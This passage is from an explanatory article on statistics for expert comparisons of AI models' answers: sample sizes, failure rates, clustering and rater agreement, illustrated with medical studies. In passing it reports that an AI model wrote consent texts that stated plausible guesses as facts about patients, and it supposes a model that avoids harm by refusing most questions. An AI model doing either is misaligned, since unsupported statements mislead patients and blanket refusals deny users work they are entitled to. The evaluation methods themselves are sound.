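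| Information about the two answers | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and referrals | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Ratings for harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, and ratings for clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of the above | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, predicted the choices slightly better than the safety ratings did. But the two sets of predictors overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.14. Either set alone could account for the remaining 0.41 of the combined pseudo-R², because the answers that clinicians rated as safer were usually also clearer, longer or more complete. The analysis can't show which of these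 qualities the clinicians were responding to.

Completeness also affects safety. In the nosebleed example, the model's answer was dangerous because it left out a warning. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on cases in which doctors had asked a specialist for advice. Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors. A clinician who prefers the more complete answer may therefore be choosing the safer one.

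Presentation does matter to clinicians, however. *MedArena* (2026) describes a website where clinicians compare two models' answers to their own questions. When the clinicians explained their choices, they mentioned depth, detail and clarity more often than factual accuracy. But the models' ranking stayed stable after the researchers controlled for length and formatting.

### How much of the conclusion survives

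The MOOVE clinicians chose the answer they preferred overall, but asking directly about safety can produce a very different tally. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues had an AI judge compare a medically trained version of Google's Gemma 3 with the original on MOOVE cases. The medical version's half-tie score was 73 percent overall but 57 percent on safety. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports a wider gap, with one model winning almost every comparison on overall preference but only about 54 percent on safety. The MOOVE results are evidence against relying on overall preference, but they are not evidence against asking experts to compare answers on safety.

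Equal harmlessness ratings don't contradict a clinician's choice either, since if both answers deserve +2, the clinician has good reason to choose the clearer one. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93 percent of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). That figure may be too high, because the same person made the choice and gave the ratings. In a similar study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine* (Klug, Burger and colleagues, 2026), specialists voted first and rated the answers afterwards. Any clinicians who worked in that order on MOOVE may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice. Elhassan and colleagues don't report how many of the equally rated pairs were two safe answers and how many were "both bad".

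The models' failure rates are hard to compare because the models answered different questions. Specialists often chose models that suited their own work, and failure rates varied widely between fields. Clinicians gave a failing mark for harmlessness to 31.2 percent of answers in pathology but only 0.3 percent in endocrinology. All five models that received questions with medical images had failure rates between 14.9 and 17.7 percent. Neither of the two most preferred models received any image questions, so images can't explain the gap between them, but other differences in their questions might. The rates also don't show how often the models would fail in everyday use, because many of the cases contain deliberate traps.

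Clinicians don't systematically favour dangerous models. The second most preferred model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in only 7.2 percent of ratings, and across the 12 models in the published table, the rank correlation between preference and failure rate is close to zero. (One of the paper's charts gives −0.64, which doesn't match the table.) Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the top two models' scores imply that GPT-OSS 120B would beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 52 percent of comparisons. A developer looking only at preference would treat them as equals, although one had two and a half times the failure rate of the other.

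The failure rates also call for caution. Elsewhere in the paper, Elhassan and colleagues report harmlessness failures of 22.0 percent on shorter questions and 36.9 percent on longer ones. Both are higher than any model's rate in the table, which is hard to explain if the figures come from the same ratings. And because no expert wrote a reference answer, the study can't show whether a doctor would have failed less often than the models.

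Clinicians usually choose the safer answer when they see a difference in safety. Given these objections, the results do not show that surface features outweigh safety. But in more than two-fifths of comparisons, clinicians rated the answers as equally safe, so they must have chosen for some other reason. A model can therefore win many comparisons without having a low failure rate.

### Consent forms with unsupported statements

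Experts can miss a safety problem even when they score each answer separately. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, studied the information given to 70 patients at a Beijing hospital before they started powerful drugs for rheumatic diseases. For each patient, the researchers took the physician's consent-form text and had an AI model, DeepSeek-V4-pro, write another from the same medical record.

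Three rheumatologists scored the texts one at a time, without knowing who had written them. Two other physicians then checked every statement against the patient's record, and a third settled their disagreements.

| | AI texts | Physicians' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Median total score | 60 | 50 |
| Median score for fidelity to the record | 4 | 4 |
| Texts with unsupported statements about the patient | 19 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
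| Texts with inaccuracies | 7 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Texts with omissions | 6 of 70 | 14 of 70 |

The AI's advantage of about 10 points came almost entirely from fuller coverage of risks, benefits and alternative treatments. The panel that designed the scoring scale also wrote the AI's instructions, which gave the AI a detailed guide to what would earn points. However, the physicians' template covered the same topics.

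In 19 texts, the AI presented a plausible guess as a fact about the patient. The rheumatologists had the same records, yet they gave the AI's and the physicians' texts nearly identical scores for fidelity. Readers can easily miss a plausible guess unless they check each statement. Unsupported statements are not always harmful, and the physicians' texts had more omissions, though that difference could be due to chance. But a tally based on the total scores would have put the AI far ahead without showing that more than a quarter of its texts contained unsupported statements.

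### What comparisons do well

Comparison can still rank answers very well. In the study by Yang and colleagues, individual lawyers picked the answer intended to be better only about two-thirds of the time. For each of the 30 tasks, the researchers also pooled the lawyers' judgments to rank the three levels of quality, then calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the intended order. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it to 0.5.

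The comparisons had a mean rank correlation of 0.908, versus 0.150 for the checklists, and took less than half the time. Pooling helps because individual mistakes tend to cancel out as long as most lawyers lean toward the correct judgment. The checklists provided less information to pool, since about three-quarters of the comparisons on single checklist items were ties.

Length may explain part of this success, as with the individual verdicts. The answer intended to be better was longer in 99.3 percent of pairs. When the researchers reversed the lengths in 300 of the pairs, its win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

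In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) collected open-ended answers from 10 to 27 AI models on each of five standard sets of questions with known answers, on subjects from school mathematics to graduate-level science. An AI judge without the answer key compared pairs of answers and chose the one it rated more likely to be correct. The resulting rankings put only 6 to 9 percent of pairs of models in the wrong order on four of the sets, but 20 percent on the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA.

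The rankings were accurate even though both answers were right, or both wrong, in about 58 percent of comparisons. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's possible bias towards related models made little difference. One reason the rankings were accurate is that the judge penalised models for repeating themselves after giving their final answer, a flaw in presentation that was more common among less accurate models.

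These results are compatible with MOOVE's because the tasks differed. Remeli and Hardt's judge decided which answer was correct, and the models answered the same questions. Yang and colleagues designed the better legal answers to be superior in every respect, from precision to completeness, so the lawyers rarely had to trade one quality against another. The MOOVE clinicians had to weigh safety against other qualities, and the questions differed from model to model.

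But even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether any of the answers are acceptable. Models that answer 90, 80 and 70 percent of questions correctly get the same ranking as models that answer 30, 20 and 10 percent correctly. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that their method can't detect "collective incompetence". Likewise, the lawyers' comparisons don't show whether the best version of a document was good enough to send to a client.

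### What a failure rate adds to a tally

In the earlier invented example, the current model had 60 wins, 300 ties and 40 losses on avoidance of harm. Suppose doctors also judge whether each of the model's 400 answers is acceptable on its own. The table shows two possible results.

| Unacceptable answers from the model (invented) | Among 60 wins | Among 300 ties | Among 40 losses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
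| First possibility | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2% |
| Second possibility | 6 | 30 | 20 | 14% |

The tally and every summary calculated from it are the same in both cases. In the second case, 36 of the 56 unacceptable answers are wins or ties, so a developer who reread only the losses would miss them.

Adjusting the tally does not solve this problem. Elhassan and colleagues propose a safer ranking that reverses a clinician's choice if the same clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This would reverse at most about 6 percent of the choices in the 5,168 comparisons with ratings. It would not change the result for any pair of equally dangerous answers, and it would still only rank the answers.

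The study by Wu and colleagues shows how different the two kinds of measure can look. The researchers estimated that doing nothing could lead to severe harm in 37 percent of their cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 percent for the AI systems. Every system did better than doing nothing, but the worst one's advice could still have led to severe harm in almost a quarter of cases.

A failure rate is only useful if the raters can recognise a failure. Remeli and Hardt used a judge that could answer only 4.9 percent of the SimpleQA questions itself. Its right-or-wrong marks on single answers put 38.2 percent of model pairs in the wrong order, while its comparisons between answers misordered 20 percent. Experts who judge whether answers are acceptable therefore need to know the subject well and, where the facts are in a record, to check the answer against it. They should also separate dangerous answers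 from merely flawed ones, which MOOVE's failure rate combines.

If doctors judge the reference answers in the same way, the two failure rates also show whether the model fails less often than the experts.

The developer still needs the tally, because a model could avoid harmful answers by refusing most questions, which would show up in the tally as many losses on completeness. A low failure rate on 400 prompts also does not rule out dangerous failures too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

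## How many comparisons are needed

The number of comparisons needed depends on what the developer wants to show. A few hundred can reveal a clear preference for one answer over another. Showing that a new model is at most slightly worse than the old one often takes more than a thousand, and showing that a dangerous mistake is very rare takes several thousand.

### Detecting a preference

Take decisive comparisons first, and suppose the model's true share of wins differs from 50 percent by a distance *δ*. In *n* comparisons, the standard error of the observed share (the typical size of its chance error) is about 0.5/√*n*. The result is significant at the 5 percent level if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 percent. For a 90 percent chance of getting that far, the true share must be another 1.28 standard errors away, because luck can pull the observed share back towards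 50 percent. The two add up to 3.24 standard errors:

*δ* = 3.24 × 0.5/√*n*, so *n* ≈ 2.63/*δ*²

| True share of wins | Decisive comparisons needed | All comparisons, if half are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 | 132 |
| 60% | 263 | 526 |
| 56% | 731 | 1,462 |
| 55% | 1,052 | 2,104 |
| 52% | 6,575 | 13,150 |

Halving the distance between the true share of wins and 50 percent quadruples the number of decisive comparisons needed. In the invented tally of 120 wins, 200 ties and 80 losses, wins make up 60 percent of the decisive comparisons, but there are only 200 of these, so the test's power is about 80 percent rather than 90.

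The formula works only with the share of wins among decisive comparisons. A developer who used the half-tie score of 55 percent instead would calculate a need for 1,052 comparisons, twice the correct 526, because the formula would treat every tie as a random win or loss.

### Lee's study of close contests

Lee used this formula to find out how often human votes can separate two AI models. The main data came from Chatbot Arena and covered 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. In six of the pairs, or 17.6 percent, the share of wins was within 10 percentage points of 50 percent. The median distance from 50 percent among those six was 7.2 points, and separating two models at that distance takes about 506 decisive votes.

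Most of the other pairs were easy to separate. The median distance across all 34 pairs was 32 points, and 26 votes are enough to separate a pair that far apart. But a developer deciding on a release usually compares a model with its own successor, and such pairs are more likely to be close.

Close contests were also more common in some other kinds of data. Among 66 pairs of models that write code, 41 percent were within 10 points of even, although voters could run the code. That figure is rough because some pairs had as few as ten decisive votes.

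Ties were most common between closely matched models, which are also the pairs that need the most decisive votes. Lee left ties out of the main analysis and calls the resulting estimates a best case. For a fairly close pair (at the 10th percentile), counting each tie as half a vote reduced the distance from 13.3 points to 10.5 and raised the estimated need from 186 votes to 300. Counting every tie against one of the models raised it to 385. Part of the increase to 300 comes from the coin-toss error described above, but a developer who budgets only for decisive comparisons will still have too few.

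Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often reflects too few judgments rather than equally good models. Six close pairs are too few to show how often this happens in practice, but the arithmetic supports the conclusion. If one model truly wins 56 percent of decisive comparisons, a study with 200 of them will miss the difference about three times in five.

Lee suggests using a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive comparisons to estimate how far the win share is from 50 percent, but a pilot that small can give a badly wrong estimate. With 50 comparisons and a 56 percent win share, the confidence interval runs from about 42 to 70 percent, so the full study might need anywhere from 66 comparisons to many thousands. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter.

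Choosing prompts more cleverly did not help much either. Lee tested a method that first looks for the types of prompt on which two models differ most, then uses the remaining comparisons on those types. It did not help on the Chatbot Arena votes, but on MT-Bench, a small set of curated prompts, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. Curated prompts can make differences easier to see, but those differences may be smaller in ordinary use.

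### Showing that a decline is small

A developer who wants to replace a model needs evidence that any decline is smaller than the margin. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a formula for the number of observations:

*N* ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² × SD² / (margin − expected decline)²

With 1.645, a model whose decline equals the margin has at most a 5 percent chance of being approved, and 1.28 again gives 90 percent power. SD is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on the same prompt.

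The standard deviation can be calculated from the table of changes for the invented candidate. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the difference in score is zero on the 288 prompts where the verdict stayed the same and 0.5 or 1 in either direction on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.28.

| Margin, in points of the half-tie score | Prompts if the models are equally good | Prompts if the candidate is 1 point worse |
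|---|---|---|
| 5 | 269 | 420 |
| 3 | 746 | 1,679 |
| 2 | 1,679 | 6,714 |

A developer who expects no decline needs about 275 prompts with a margin of 5 points and about 1,700 with a margin of 2 points. The number rises steeply if the candidate is slightly worse but still acceptable.

The 5-point margin in earlier examples applied to wins minus losses, so it equals only 2.5 points on the half-tie score. Demonstrating non-inferiority with that margin takes about 1,075 prompts. With 400 prompts, a candidate exactly as good as the current model would pass only about 56 percent of the time.

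The formula worked in Hong and colleagues' simulations, where an acceptable model passed 91.4 percent of the time at the sample size calculated for 90 percent power. But they estimated the SD from a very large simulated pilot, and a developer will usually have much less data. If the true SD were 0.40 instead of 0.28, the number of prompts needed would double.

Some researchers choose the margin to fit the data they have. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, used a margin of 2 points because it was the smallest that 2,000 test items could support. They advise anyone for whom errors have serious consequences to use a smaller margin. For a safety decision, evaluators should set the margin according to how much harm is acceptable, then work out how many prompts that margin requires.

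Testing two models on 1,679 prompts takes 3,358 comparisons. Lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues needed 1.9 minutes per comparison, and at that rate the work would take about 106 hours. Each GDPval comparison took an hour or more, which would bring the total to well over 3,000 hours.

### Rare but serious failures

Neither formula is much use for a mistake that occurs once in a thousand answers, since most samples of 400 would not contain one.

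If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that is still plausible when the sample has no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, specialists in drug safety use it when a side effect has not appeared in a trial.

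| Clean answers, with no failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If none of 400 sampled answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be 1 in 134. At a million answers a day, that would be about 7,500 dangerous answers daily. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers if none is dangerous, or about 4,700 if one is.

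Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent. After 520 clean answers, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by about 93 percent. If the possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result reduces the odds by only 23 percent. A clean test of this size is good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

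Detecting an increase in a rare failure is even harder. A developer would need about 31,000 answers from each model to have a 90 percent chance of noticing that the rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000.

Doctors can't read that many. A better approach is to write prompts that are likely to provoke the failure. Kaur gives an example with made-up rates, in which a test draws a harmful answer from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time. One attempt that draws no harmful answer is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. But failures on such prompts do not show how often users would meet the problem. A test that safe and unsafe models fail equally often provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however many failures it produces.

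### Why ten raters on one prompt are not ten prompts

These numbers apply only if each comparison provides independent information. If ten doctors compare the same two answers about a nosebleed, the developer learns a lot about that pair but nothing about how the model handles burns.

The formula given earlier for correlated criteria also applies to raters. If the correlation between the doctors' verdicts is 0.5, using ten doctors instead of one reduces the variance to (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 0.55, of its original value. Ten doctors then provide as much information as 1.8 independent verdicts, and a thousand would provide just under 2. A study with 40 prompts and ten doctors per prompt has 400 verdicts but only about as much information as 73 prompts with one doctor each.

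Extra raters still help reduce individual error, which matters more when experts often disagree. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons based on real ratings of offensive or unsafe text. For some measures, the most efficient design had 100 raters for each of ten conversations. However, those measures assessed how well a model reproduced the whole range of human opinion, and the simulated difference between the models was large. For a question about medical accuracy across hundreds of topics, adding prompts will usually help more than adding raters.

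#### Related prompts

Prompts can overlap too. Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. With *m* observations per cluster and a correlation of *ρ* within it, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times the variance for independent observations. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) applies this correction to 480 human ratings that cover only ten medical questions. With 48 ratings per question, even a correlation of 0.05 would make the 480 ratings equivalent to about 143 independent ones.

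Suppose the 400 prompts in the invented example are 100 questions, each worded in four ways, and the correlation between wordings is 0.6. The variance is then 2.8 times as large. The confidence interval for the model's 10-point lead, which was 3 to 17 points, widens to about −1.5 to 21.5 points. It now includes zero, so the lead is no longer significant.

The effect can be just as large in real tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured it on three sets of questions that AI companies use to test models.

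| Test | How the questions overlap | True standard error compared with the usual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several questions about each passage | 3.05 times |
| MGSM | 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 times |
| RACE-H | Several questions about each passage | 1.10 times |

The 2,500 questions in MGSM therefore provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. A developer who translates 40 health questions into ten languages will likewise have fewer than 400 independent questions.

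To apply Miller's correction, the analyst subtracts the average score from each score, adds up the results within each cluster, and then squares the totals to estimate the variance. The estimate then fully reflects errors that go in the same direction within a cluster. Another method is to resample the data repeatedly while keeping each cluster whole, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. That paper also cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small, which would mean that correct intervals are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

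Ignoring clusters can make confidence intervals very unreliable. In simulations with 100 to 300 strongly related observations per cluster, Hong and colleagues found that 95 percent intervals that ignored clustering often contained the true value only 20 to 40 percent of the time, while corrected intervals contained it about 91 to 96 percent of the time. The correction was slightly less reliable with 50 clusters than with 200, because its accuracy depends on the number of independent clusters rather than the total number of observations.

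#### Doctors who judge many prompts

Verdicts from the same doctor also form a cluster. If five doctors judge 80 prompts each and the correlation within each doctor's verdicts is 0.05, the 400 verdicts carry as much information as about 81 independent ones. If 40 doctors judge ten prompts each, the figure rises to about 276. Comparing two models on the same prompts with the same doctor removes part of this effect, since a strict doctor will probably be strict with both.

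One dataset used by Pandita and colleagues consisted of online comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for the batches, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures and at least doubled on the others.

### Looking at the results early

A developer who checks the tally as verdicts arrive and stops once the result is significant is more likely to get a false positive, because each check is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05 by luck. With five equally spaced checks, the probability of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 percent. In a simulation with 100 checks, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found false positives in 37.6 percent of studies. Adding prompts because a result is "almost significant" causes the same problem.

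One solution is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. For five looks, the standard Pocock correction requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each look, which keeps the overall risk at 5 percent. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied it to 206 models that interpret images. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points avoided 80 percent of the testing. Those models had answered very large sets of questions, and a study with 400 expert comparisons has much less room to cut.

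A newer method, the e-process, lets a developer check the results at any time. It works like a series of fair bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets a fifth of the current total on the model in every decisive comparison, at even odds. If the model and the expert are equally good, the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 5 percent. The developer can therefore stop and declare a preference as soon as the total reaches $20. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses this principle to rank several models.

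After 120 wins and 80 losses, the gambler would have about $56. The chance of ever reaching that amount by luck is at most 1 in 56, or 0.018, compared with a p-value of 0.006 from the ordinary test. A test that allows stopping at any time therefore has somewhat less power.

### Small groups, languages and criteria

A sample that is large enough overall can be far too small for the groups within it. The table applies the earlier formulas to parts of the 400-prompt test, assuming that half the comparisons are ties and the SD is 0.28.

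| Prompts in the group | Share of wins detectable with 90% power | Smallest half-tie margin for 90% power | Failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 61% | 4.1 points | 0.75% |
| 200 | 66% | 5.8 points | 1.5% |
| 100 | 73% | 8.2 points | 3.0% |
| 40 | 86% | 13.0 points | 7.2% |

The 40 prompts about medicines for children could reveal a severe decline but not a moderate one. To test ten such groups with a margin of 5 points in each, the developer would need about 2,700 prompts. Even then, if each test had 90 percent power and the results were independent, an equally good candidate would pass all ten only 35 percent of the time.

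Each language should have its own sample because good results in one may not carry over to another. Brom and Weigang studied a model that chooses from a list of options and reports how confident it is. They used English data to set a confidence level above which at least 95 percent of its choices should be right. The same level gave that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Such a failure would be hard to detect with ten prompts per language, the number used in the SEDATE study.

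Ties can leave a criterion underpowered even when raters apply it to every prompt. In the earlier example, the current model had 60 wins, 300 ties and 40 losses on avoidance of harm. Only a quarter of the comparisons were decisive, so detecting a win rate of 60 percent of the decisive comparisons would take about 1,050 prompts, compared with 526 on accuracy.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed in any of ten independent groups, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a significant difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a standard correction, Holm's method. With ten groups, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real declines in small groups even harder to detect.

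The developer can collect extra prompts for the few groups where a decline would do the most damage. If children's medicines then make up 40 percent of the test but only 10 percent of real questions, the analyst has to give those prompts less weight in the overall tally. For groups that remain small, the developer should publish the interval with the result.

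## How far expert raters agree

A second doctor who read the two nosebleed answers might reverse the first doctor's verdict. Collecting more verdicts will average out the mistake if one of them was tired or careless, but it won't resolve the disagreement if they have different ideas of what good advice looks like. A single figure for agreement rarely shows a developer which of these is the cause.

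### Five measures of agreement

Raw agreement, *A*, is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. If two doctors judge the same 400 pairs for accuracy and match on 280, *A* is 70 percent. But they would match on some pairs by luck even if they never read the answers. Cohen's kappa subtracts an allowance for this, *C*:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*C* is the agreement expected if both raters assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. It equals the two raters' shares for each verdict multiplied together, then added up across the verdicts. If both doctors use the mix in the invented tally (30 percent wins, 50 percent ties and 20 percent losses), *C* is 0.30² + 0.50² + 0.20² = 0.38, and kappa is 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

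Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different allowance, *G*:

AC1 = (*A* − *G*) / (1 − *G*), where *G* = Σ *q*(1 − *q*) / (*K* − 1)

*q* is each verdict's average share across the raters, and *K* is the number of possible verdicts. In the example, *G* is (0.21 + 0.25 + 0.16)/2 = 0.31 and AC1 is 0.57. The two measures are close in this case, but they differ more when one verdict dominates, because *C* then rises and *G* falls.

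Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing verdicts, and it can treat a win against a loss as a bigger disagreement than a win against a tie. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) points out that it doesn't distinguish a consistently strict rater from a careless one.

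The intraclass correlation is mainly for ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters and random error. Researchers can calculate it for a single rater or for the average of several, and it is higher for the average. They also choose whether to count it as disagreement when one rater always gives one point less than another. The four clinical studies described below do count it.

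### The kappa paradox

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 908 of the criticisms, two scientists worked independently, first deciding whether the criticism was correct. The counts in this table are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

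| Criticisms written by | Both said "correct" | Both said "incorrect" | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 470 | 11 | 87 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewers | 273 | 25 | 42 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The scientists' agreement on the human reviewers' criticisms looks very weak by kappa but very strong by AC1. About 90 percent of the verdicts were "correct", and two people giving verdicts at random in that proportion would agree 83 percent of the time. Kappa uses that figure as its chance rate, and the scientists' actual agreement of 84.7 percent is barely higher. The chance rate used in AC1 is only 17 percent. Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one outcome accounts for more than 60 percent of cases.

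Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as their main measure for this reason, and many researchers do the same. But the low kappa is a useful warning for anyone looking for faults. Ninety-eight of the human reviewers' criticisms were rejected by at least one scientist, but only 11 were rejected by both. When one scientist called a human reviewer's criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 20 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the AI reviewers' criticisms. Kappa reflects that difference, while AC1 hardly changes. The AI reviewers had to quote evidence for every point, which may have made their mistakes easier to recognise.

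The same disagreement would make a failure rate almost meaningless. The human reviewers' failure rate is 2 percent if a criticism counts as a failure only when both scientists reject it, and 17 percent if one rejection is enough. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking agreement separately for each category, which would reveal this problem.

Kappa can even fall below zero when raters mostly agree. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers judged whether answers were free of invented content. They gave the same verdict on 74 percent of the answers, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was negative.

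### Criteria on which most pairs tie

A criterion with many ties behaves the same way. In the earlier example, the current model had 15 percent wins, 75 percent ties and 10 percent losses on avoidance of harm. Suppose two doctors both give verdicts in those proportions and agree on 70 percent of pairs, as they did on accuracy. The last row of the table shows the result if the second doctor stops judging the answers and calls every pair a tie.

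| Two doctors' verdicts (invented) | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 50% ties | 70% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Avoidance of harm, 75% ties | 70% | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Avoidance of harm, second doctor always calls a tie | 75% | 0.00 | 0.72 |

The doctor who stopped reading produces the highest raw agreement and the highest AC1. Kappa is correctly zero, because that doctor's verdicts contain no information about the answers. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a real case in which kappa was 0.000 because one annotator always chose the most common category. The paper relies on AC1 and raw agreement instead, and describes the annotators as consistently reliable. That may be true if nearly every item belonged in that category, but none of these measures can rule out an annotator who wasn't paying attention. Evaluators can check for this by including some pairs with a known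 difference, as described earlier.

If both doctors call every pair a tie, raw agreement is 100 percent and kappa is undefined, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

### Three psychiatrists rate answers about mental health

In the examples so far, the raters may have made mistakes. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied experts who disagreed for reasons they could explain. The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and collected 360 answers from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it. The psychiatrists had first practised together for 90 minutes, and they had a written description of every point on each scale.

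| Criterion | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
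| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By a common guideline, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, and every single-rater figure is below that threshold. The three criteria most closely related to safety had the lowest reliability.

#### Disagreement in a consistent direction

Much of the disagreement was systematic. Rater A, the first psychiatrist, gave a higher rating than Rater C in 52 percent of comparisons and a lower one in 15 percent. The gap was widest on boundaries, where A averaged 3.8 and C averaged 2.1. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

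In interviews afterwards, rater C said an answer earned a high mark only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, B worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat and not try again, and C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies and that better training wouldn't remove the disagreement.

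The wording of the scale may also have lowered agreement. The boundaries criterion covers whether the answer explains the AI's limits and whether it recommends professional help. The description of a 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". An answer that has no disclaimer but refers the user to a doctor doesn't fit that description or the one for a 4, so A and C each had to decide which half mattered more. Two separate questions would probably have produced more agreement. The psychiatrists also rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same answer a different rating the second time.

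Jafari and colleagues seem to have misread C's harm ratings. C's average ratings for severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of the three experts. On the published scale a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently considered the answers the safest, not the most harmful as the paper concludes. C was therefore strict about disclaimers but lenient about harm, which is harder to reconcile with a single demanding philosophy. Ratings that bunch near 5 also lower the intraclass correlation, much as a dominant verdict lowers kappa, so the experts may have disagreed less about harm than the low correlations suggest.

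#### The highest-stakes answers

The experts disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between a rating and the mean rating for the same answer. The deviation was 0.60 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is modest, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

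Comparing each answer with a reference answer would have removed part of the disagreement, because a rater who gives everything a 2 is no stricter than anyone else when choosing the better of two answers. But C would probably have called many pairs a tie on boundaries, and A and B would still have chosen winners for different reasons.

### What more raters can add

In the diabetes study described earlier, *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, three specialists rated each of 288 answers. The intraclass correlation for overall quality was 0.272 for one rater and 0.529 for the average of three, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

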